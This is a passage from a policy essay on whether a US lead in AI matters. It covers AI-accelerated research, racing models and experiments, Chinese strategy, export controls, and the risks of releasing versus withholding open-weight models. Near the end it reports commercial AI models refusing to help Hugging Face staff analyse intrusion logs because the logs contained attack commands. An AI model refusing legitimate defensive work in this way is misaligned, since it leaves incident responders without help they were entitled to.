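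Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the researchers themselves must have sped up much more than overall progress has, because human labour is only one input into better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one input into better models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates that doubling overall progress took roughly a tenfold gain in labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. Cotra finds this alarming because the gain could compound. Her estimate also lends some support to Arbel and Tokson, since a tenfold gain in labour that only doubles progress is an example of diminishing returns.

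Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up AI caused. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and after accounting for that, he puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. If chips explain much of the speed-up, a rival country that can't buy them will find it harder to copy, even with the same models to help its research.

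OpenAI's figures also show a speed-up. The company published a measure of how well 13 of its models, before the later stages of training, predicted text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This doesn't mean the models became seven times better at anything a user would notice, and it isn't possible to tell from the data whether AI assistance, more compute or a change in the training material contributed most to the speed-up.

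Kaplan's note supports both sides of the argument. He writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. In a May paper urging tighter chip controls, Anthropic had written that most gains had historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true because they cover different periods, but the newer one makes the American lead look easier to lose. A rival can copy an algorithm by hiring someone who knows it, which isn't possible with a data centre. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a different conclusion the same day, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, progress may keep accelerating even if training runs don't grow much.

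Some algorithms are more useful to a laboratory with many chips than to one with few. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency by only 10 per cent in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson thinks such algorithms count slightly against runaway improvement on fixed compute. They also mean that a laboratory with few chips could steal the leader's best idea and gain little from it.

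The evidence supports the claim that AI progress has accelerated and that AI itself is responsible for a substantial part of the acceleration. It doesn't show whether *r* is above the level at which a lead grows by itself, and nobody outside the laboratories has the data to find out. The argument that a lead grows by itself also assumes that the follower copies nothing, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If rivals always get the leader's methods within four months, the leader can never be more than about four months ahead, however fast both are moving. But four months of very fast progress might be enough to do something irreversible, and the spread of models does less to rebut this argument for a lead than any other.

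### Seeing a danger first

The leader's defenders can also study a dangerous ability before anyone else has it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The makers of the Firefox browser were among them, and Anthropic reports that they fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025.

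In an independent review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, but was less sure that the model had made much practical difference to finding them. Finding flaws matters more to defenders, who have to know about a flaw before they can fix it, whereas attackers also have to turn it into a working exploit. The number of Firefox fixes suggests that Mythos helped with finding flaws too, but the count doesn't show how serious the bugs were or how many an older model would have caught.

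Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, but defenders had only about four and a half months before GLM-5.3 matched it on one exploit-writing benchmark. An organisation that joined Glasswing in April and finished its repairs by August was ready in time. A water company that needed a year would have been exposed for more than seven months even if it had started on the first day, and most water companies weren't invited to join Glasswing.

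A fix also protects only the users who install it. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers within days, but a hospital may run the same old software for years because staff are afraid to interrupt the machines that depend on it. Publishing a fix can even put such users in more danger for a while, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. More preparation time is therefore worth much less without a way to get fixes to slow and badly funded organisations.

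Who holds the lead matters. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Mythos first, China's government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. That is plausible, and a state with such a tool wouldn't have to tell anyone. People in Beijing have reason for the same worry, since they can't be sure what American agencies did with Mythos before August.

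However, Glasswing also benefits people outside the United States. A Firefox user in Shanghai gets the same repairs as one in Chicago. Preparation time is the clearest benefit a lead has produced so far, and it is largely a public good. It depends more on some developer being first and behaving responsibly than on any country staying ahead permanently.

### Making better use of the same technology

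The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the assumption behind the previous arguments that power comes from having the best model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy gains the most from it, even if others invented it. These technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, can improve almost every industry but take decades to do so. Ding says the conventional explanation of how technology shifts power between countries doesn't account for them. In that explanation, a country pioneers a new industry and earns large profits while it has that industry to itself.

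Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put these methods to work. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. But the United States kept its position because its businesses adopted computers more widely.

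If Ding is right about AI, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than how many hospitals, factories and offices learn to use it well. This weakens the usual case for racing, but it doesn't support the claim that no country can gain a lasting advantage. Even when models spread everywhere, countries still differ in their ability to use them, because a skilled workforce can't be copied as a model can. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it. Its factories are a partial exception, given how many robots they install. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

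Ding's theory rests on a handful of industrial revolutions, and AI may not follow the same pattern. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can already rewrite a company's software so that the company can use the agent. If agents take over much of the work of adoption, the historical pattern would be little help in predicting whether countries with few engineers would catch up quickly or whoever has the most compute would pull ahead.

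Andrea and Mauro Gilli find an even longer-lasting advantage in weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) argues that modern weapons have become so complex that an imitator needs much of the original maker's industrial experience. It therefore rejects the common belief that globalisation and cyber-espionage make military technology easy to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code, compared with 1.7 million for the F-22.

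"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts to catch up with a rival's military technology. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* within a few years, using shipyards and skills it largely had already. China had stolen American designs and far more information than Germany had, yet it struggled to match the F-22, particularly its engines. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, with Russian engines at first. China has since put its own engines in the J-20 and built it in large numbers. Complexity didn't stop China, but it caused a delay of around 12 years, compared with months for AI models.

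A model's weights are an exception to this argument, because someone can copy the file perfectly without understanding how the model works. The argument still applies to a weapon that uses the model. An air force that wants AI to direct a fleet of drones also needs sensors, secure communications, data from its own exercises, trained crews and spare parts. A country that steals the model still has to acquire the rest, which may take years.

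Gilli and Gilli's case is weaker for cheap weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that both armies in Ukraine already use drones that can pick out and strike targets without a human's explicit permission. Many of these drones are small and built largely from commercial parts. Future models might also supply some of the engineering experience that imitators lack. So the advantage probably lasts longest in submarines, stealth aircraft and large integrated networks, and is shortest in weapons that a small workshop can assemble.

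### Setting terms and affording to slow down

The leading country might also use its position to bargain. Anthropic says that democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. It argues that if China were close behind, companies would skip precautions to release sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

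The historical evidence for this is mixed at best. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946 when it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were in place, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when they were roughly equal. A country that is behind has a reason to reject terms that would keep it there, and it may suspect that the leader is offering them to preserve its advantage. Bauschard similarly asks Amodei how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

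Even without any agreement, a lead can be useful because the leader can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

A country that slows down alone can't gain more time than the lead it starts with without falling behind. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its pace while China carries on as before. The lead is gone after 12 months, but the Americans have made only six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months. Slowing down more sharply would use up the lead sooner but gain the same amount. Most measurements put the American lead at four to eight months, well short of Amodei's year or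 two. To gain that much time, the United States would need the much longer lead that Anthropic hopes for, or China would have to slow down too.

This assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese laboratories get much of their progress from distilling American models and copying American methods, they will slow down when the Americans do, and the same lead will give America more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei admits that a company at the front "also accelerates the field". If the same is true of countries, a slowdown would reduce America's lead less than it seems. Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, consider only what America would lose, but how much China would gain depends on how much of its progress is its own.

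### Which benefits need a large lead

These benefits call for very different kinds of lead.

| Benefit | Lead it requires | What it could amount to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running far more copies of a model | A large, lasting lead in chips | A lasting lead in what AI produces |
| Self-improvement | Perhaps only months, if the feedback is strong and rivals can't copy the methods in time | A decisive strategic advantage |
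| Preparation time | As many months as the repairs take | Temporary protection, much of it shared with other countries |
| Better use | None in models, but years in skills and organisation | A lasting economic or military lead |
| Slowing down | At least as long as the time gained, if rivals don't slow down too | No victory, since it uses up the lead |
| Setting terms | A large one that the rival doesn't expect to close soon | A victory only if the rival accepts the terms |

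Only AI self-improvement could turn a short lead into something close to victory in the sense that worries people most. It is also the benefit with the least public evidence, and the leader would need to be able to control what it had built. Advantages in chips and adoption are much better established and can last for years. An official who wants the United States to be richer and better armed than China would count them as winning, but neither would stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to break into an American hospital's computer systems.

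The United States already has a lead of a few months, which is enough time to prepare. Whether water companies and hospitals can get help during the first six months affects the benefit more than extending the lead to seven or eight.

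## How racing affects safety and the pace of spread

A lead of only months would still be worth pursuing if racing did no harm. Critics say racing does harm in three ways: it makes developers less careful, leads China to race harder, and spreads dangerous capabilities to more people sooner. The evidence for each claim is different, so a government could reasonably accept one and reject the others.

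### A model of why competitors take less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

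A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. But it already had one chance in *n* of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

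*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more care when *µ* is high, because skill then decides the winner more than risk-taking does.

The table applies the paper's formulas to *µ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
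| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, more teams, more enmity or more information never makes a disaster less likely, but there are exceptions at other values. For instance, if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

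In the model, information about capabilities is dangerous because close competitors learn that they are close. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

Both sides of the debate can use this formula. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give "room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of it to improve safety. In the model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead this way and China would not attack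 first. Critics of the race can add that the spread of capabilities keeps shrinking Δ, and that reducing enmity works as well as increasing the lead. With the same lead of 0.5 but half the enmity, the strongest team chooses complete safety.

The model has one winner and one decisive moment, so it fits badly with the critics' view that AI competition has no finish line. The critics can still use it to predict how leaders who believe in a finish line will behave.

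### An experiment with an idealised race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 471 people online, paired them up and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it.

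The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, over four times what anyone could earn from nine rounds of choices. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a cap of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of the nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of a setback.

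Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Choices under the 10 per cent cap, which the researchers added later, differed from those under the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, but its regressions and discussion suggest that players chose Unsafe more often when the risk was lowest.

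The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In a simple regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the most detailed regression, this ratio was 1.8 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. A different method, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, reduced the ratio to about 1.3, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

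The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of that player choosing Unsafe. In other situations the relationship was weak or reversed. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. In reality, a company that is behind can have a disastrous accident without ever taking the lead.

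The experiment can't show that racing makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group of players without a rival. We also can't learn much about states from it, because the players risked only their own winnings and immediately saw what their opponent had done. A government usually can't see how carefully a foreign laboratory tests its models, and an AI disaster could harm people everywhere. The finding that most plausibly applies to states is that people tend to become reckless when their rival is reckless, and by the same logic, one side's care might encourage the other's.

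### Giving up rules for speed

Politicians have used the race to justify removing safety rules. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety reporting on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks then said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with the order without asking whether China would do the same. Since the release could not have caused Trump's decision, the race may have been partly a justification for something he wanted to do anyway. Hegseth's memorandum on imperfect alignment is still the clearest case of an official accepting danger for the sake of speed.

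Abiri calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The case that safety rules don't slow developers much relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, which has mostly found small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also argues that deregulation makes the country less safe, first by making disinformation and cyberattacks easier, then by doing the same for biological weapons, and finally by encouraging governments to deploy systems they can't control.

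The comparison with environmental rules is doubtful. A carmaker can absorb a few months' delay, but requiring three months of testing before each AI release could use up much of a lead of four to eight months. And if Abiri is right that good rules barely slow developers down, a government could race and keep the rules. Racing would then not have to make AI less safe, and the harm would come from officials wrongly believing that they must choose between racing and rules.

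### Does talk of a race create one?

In international relations, a *security dilemma* arises when a state arms itself for protection, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less secure, even if neither wanted a fight. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor "manufactures" such a dilemma. In their account, each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more, and each round of investment seems to confirm that the race is real.

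Liu and Widder compared how officials and the public in both countries discussed DeepSeek. The company had trained its R1 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened so it could legally sell them in China. American officials took R1's success as evidence that US export controls leaked and needed tightening. Xinhua, China's state news agency, took it as evidence that the controls had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate. The public was less interested in national victory. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

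The study shows that both governments could use the same event to support what they were already doing, but not what either would have done without talk of a race. The order of events is also a problem for Arbel and Tokson's claim. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and according to Transformer, American fears of losing a race to China began after that.

There is better evidence that China reacted to American actions than to American talk. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that two waves of American technology controls had pushed China's effort to make its own chips "into high gear". Chinese firms supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone supplied at least 90 per cent before 2023. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, so the controls sped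 up an existing plan. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

### Is China racing for the most advanced AI?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, rather than to build AGI. Transformer reports that the government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government has not pooled the country's compute in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) likewise describes a government preoccupied with adoption it can monitor and steer.

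Chinese companies also spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. But this is weak evidence about what China wants, because Chinese companies have less capital and can't buy the best chips, so they may be trying just as hard while spending less.

Chinese AI companies' ambitions seem increasingly similar to those of American companies. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the developer Zhipu (Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese firms now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical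 journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, although it did not call for slowing down.

The Chinese government does not appear to be racing for superintelligence, but some Chinese companies are heading towards self-improving AI, and Beijing could change its mind. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Beijing's balance between controlling AI and promoting it has shifted with how advanced China's leaders think their country is. If those leaders came to believe that the United States was about to pull decisively ahead, they might start the race that many Americans think is already under way. Rendall and colleagues fear this outcome, but they also point out that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed sales of H200 chips to China.

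### How companies use the race

American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, often when they wanted something from the government. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

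Opponents of safety rules regularly cited the race with China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When OpenAI commented on the government's AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

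Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants stricter chip controls so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since the race can be used to argue for either policy, it probably doesn't settle which is right. A claim that is useful to a company can still be true, and some of the people making this one plainly believe it. Transformer also discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder has close links with Anthropic and also supported research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls.

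### Does a faster leader speed up the spread?

How racing affects the pace of spread depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading laboratory would normally reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and open-weight models would follow in month 18. If the leader races, it gets there in month 8.

| How followers make progress | Open models arrive | Preparation time |
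| --- | --- | --- |
| No racing | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Racing, followers work independently | Month 18 | 10 months |
| Racing, followers stay six months behind by copying | Month 14 | 6 months |

Racing gives defenders four more months with the capability before it spreads, provided the followers work independently. If the followers copy, racing brings the danger to everyone four months earlier and defenders gain nothing.

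Arbel and Tokson argue that followers depend heavily on the leader. They write that the American lead rested largely on chips and capital before OpenAI released o1. Once o1 showed that a new method worked, the contest moved to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate with the hardware they had. Anthropic's accounts of large-scale distillation also suggest that followers copy the leader. Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier even though progress there sped up in 2026, which would be surprising if the followers were learning nothing from it.

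But they may have sped up for their own reasons, such as using AI in their own research. Chan told the committee that distillation can improve a model only so much and that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. The truth probably lies between the last two rows of the table. In that case, racing makes dangerous capabilities spread sooner, but by less than it speeds up the leader.

### What the chip controls did to Chinese models

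The American export controls may have changed the kind of models Chinese companies build. Chan says companies short of chips had to find ways to do more with fewer. DeepSeek reduced the computation its models need to process long texts, and Z.ai adopted its method. Moonshot and Alibaba worked on storing each number in a model with less precision.

Storing each model parameter in fewer bytes makes it easier for capabilities to reach people with little hardware. Kimi K3 needs 18 H100 chips, but it would need 70 if it stored each parameter in two bytes, once a common standard. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the limits on chips could just as easily have encouraged innovation in China as held it back.

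Yet American companies also work on such savings, because running models costs them money. The controls also clearly hurt DeepSeek. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. With more chips, DeepSeek might have trained stronger models and published those instead.

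The controls are even harder to blame for open release. Meta had no shortage of chips when it published the weights of its Llama models. Chan thinks Chinese companies release their models openly mainly to win users, and it has worked, since developers now download Chinese models from Hugging Face more than American ones. A company that can't afford enough chips to serve the world may have an extra reason to let customers run its models themselves, but no one has shown that this was the deciding reason. On balance, the controls have probably delayed powerful Chinese models but made them cheaper to run once they arrive.

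### Would companies race anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry. Kyle Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, notes that their rivalry gets most of the attention, although he thinks the rivalry between the US and China is bigger. Arbel and Tokson accept that normal competitive pressure would remain without a national race, but they expect companies would still take time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued.

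Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to this objection. If everyone knows everyone's capability, two national programmes with an enmity of 1 have a 42 per cent chance of disaster, and five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45 per cent chance. The inputs are invented, but the results show that several less hostile rivals can be as dangerous as two more hostile ones. Ending the contest with China would not by itself make AI development careful.

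The national race matters more for how governments respond to commercial pressure. A government can require every company in its country to run the same tests, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by being careful. Opponents of such requirements cite competition with China, as they did in the campaign against SB 1047.

### If only one country slows down

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument in AI safety discussions that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why this persuades people who expect the first country with superintelligence to overpower all others. They think that falling behind even briefly could put a country behind permanently, so they treat staying ahead as essential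 even though they aren't sure it will work.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this worry. In it, a leader with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the leader alone raised its level to 0.8, the second team could win by choosing a level just below 0.3. The chance of disaster would then rise from 50 to about 70 per cent, because it depends on the winner's safety level.

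Thompson's four-step argument only counts against slowing down by more than the US lead. It also assumes that China would try to take the lead if the US slowed down. China's government has not clearly shown that it would, and Chinese laboratories would progress more slowly with less American work to copy. The risk of handing over the lead is therefore real but smaller than the argument implies. It is greatest if self-improving AI can turn a lead of a few months into a permanent advantage.

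A country also has options other than racing at full speed or stopping alone. It can slow down a little, then slow down more only if its rival does the same, much as many players in the experiment answered Safe with Safe. Those players could see each other's choices after every round, but two governments would need another way to know how carefully the other side was working.

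## Whether one country can hold back what another releases

A government that wants to stop a dangerous capability from spreading can order its own companies to withhold the models that have it. The US Commerce Department came close to doing this on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). It could do this because the weights were on machines it controlled.

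No American department can do the same to a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. A capability stays out of public reach only while every developer that has it holds it back. Suppose ten developers in several countries each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing a capability this year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If one country stopped five of them, the chance would still be 41 per cent.

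### Marginal risk

Withholding a model may achieve little when something similar is already available. Researchers often judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with available substitutes. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for this test in a 2024 paper on open models. Publishing a second model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would add little risk from people who can already run GLM-5.3, even though both models are dangerous.

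The test works better for a single release decision than for a series. If ten developers each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully say that its release added little, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. Two developers with equally good models can also each justify publishing by saying that the other is about to. Each would be right if the other went ahead, but if both waited, the capability would stay closed.

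### How long each group waits for a substitute

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out marginal risk separately for each group of users. In the paper's scenario, a laboratory must decide whether to publish a model that is useful for both attack and defence. If it withholds the model, *sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and rich criminal groups, will look for a substitute. *Defenders*, the many organisations and independent programmers who protect software and networks, will also look for one. *Opportunists* are attackers with few resources, who use whatever is easy to get.

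The wait for a substitute is random. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate of 0.95 a year (λ_S) and defenders at 0.70 (λ_D). The average wait is 1/λ, or about 13 months for the adversaries and 17 for the defenders.

Each rate is the sum of the rates for separate routes, such as theft, distillation, independent development and foreign releases. An invented split of the adversaries' 0.95 might be 0.40 from foreign open-weight releases, 0.35 from theft and distillation, and 0.20 from their own development. With that split, a government that stopped all theft and distillation would reduce the total to 0.60 and lengthen the average wait from 13 months to 20. That would help, but foreign open-weight releases, the largest route, would remain open.

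After *t* years, the chance that a group has found a substitute is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If the laboratory publishes the model, that chance becomes 1 at once. Release therefore adds the difference, multiplied by *q*, the usefulness of the capability to the group:

added capability = *q* · e^(−λ*t*).

| Years after the decision | Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | Defenders (λ = 0.70) | Opportunists with no other route (λ ≈ 0) |
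| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | *q* |
| 1 | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | *q* |
| 2 | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | *q* |

Releasing a model helps sophisticated adversaries less than it helps defenders, because the adversaries would be more likely to find a substitute without it. Withholding the model delays only those who have no substitute, and many of them may be the people that withholding it was meant to protect.

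The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates this. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. We can't judge from one incident how often this happens. A commercial provider could also solve the problem with an emergency service for verified responders, as Commey suggests.

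### Why this does not show that release is better

The table shows who gains capability, but whether release does good also depends on how much harm each group prevents or causes with it. Suppose *q* is 1 for everyone, and each unit of capability prevents one unit of harm in defenders' hands, causes one unit in sophisticated adversaries' hands, and causes a tenth of a unit in opportunists' hands. After one year, release prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, so it prevents slightly more than it causes. If opportunists cause two-tenths of a unit instead, release causes 0.59 units of harm, which is more than it prevents. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

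Commey then subtracts a one-time cost for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. Such a loss could occur if, for instance, researchers discovered a year later that the AI model helps with something much worse than hacking. In the baseline, this cost is 0.38 for a release with safeguards, 0.52 for one with hardly any, and zero for controlled access. At Commey's discount rate of 35 per cent a year, a cost of 0.38 is equivalent to losing 0.13 every year for ever. Anyone who thinks a released AI model could contribute to a catastrophe can enter a cost high enough to outweigh every benefit, and nothing in Commey's model can show that the figure is wrong.

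Different rates can also reverse which group gains more from release. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82*q* for adversaries after a year and 0.22*q* for defenders. Commey calls the baseline rates "illustrative assumptions" and says the evidence does not settle the real ones. The British estimate that open models trail by four to seven months compares release dates, so it doesn't measure how long a hospital or a criminal gang takes to obtain a model and put it to use. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which means many people can download it but lack the hardware to use it.

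Commey's assumption that opportunists have almost no other route seems the most doubtful one for the argument about spread. Opportunists can download a foreign open-weight model as easily as anyone else, if they can get the hardware. If that route alone had a rate of 0.40, release would add 0.67*q* for them after a year instead of *q*. Withholding a model helps most against opportunists, and foreign releases steadily reduce that benefit.

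A laboratory can also give selected defenders early access and publish later. This works if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and have a head start of τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With a one-year head start, the chance is 70 per cent at the baseline value of μ, where repairs take five months on average. For organisations that take two years on average to make repairs, it is 26 per cent.

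In the baseline case, this staged approach does best, followed by immediate release with safeguards, controlled access, and release with minimal safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44 per cent of them, staged release in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and release with minimal safeguards in 7 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, did best in 8 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32 per cent with wide ones.

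If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding a model takes nothing away from that state. The remaining reasons to withhold it are to keep the capability from opportunists and to avoid irreversible losses, and they have to outweigh what defenders would gain from its release. Where China already has the capability, this rules out the common argument that an American company must keep its weights closed to stop China from getting it.

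### The American dispute over open weights

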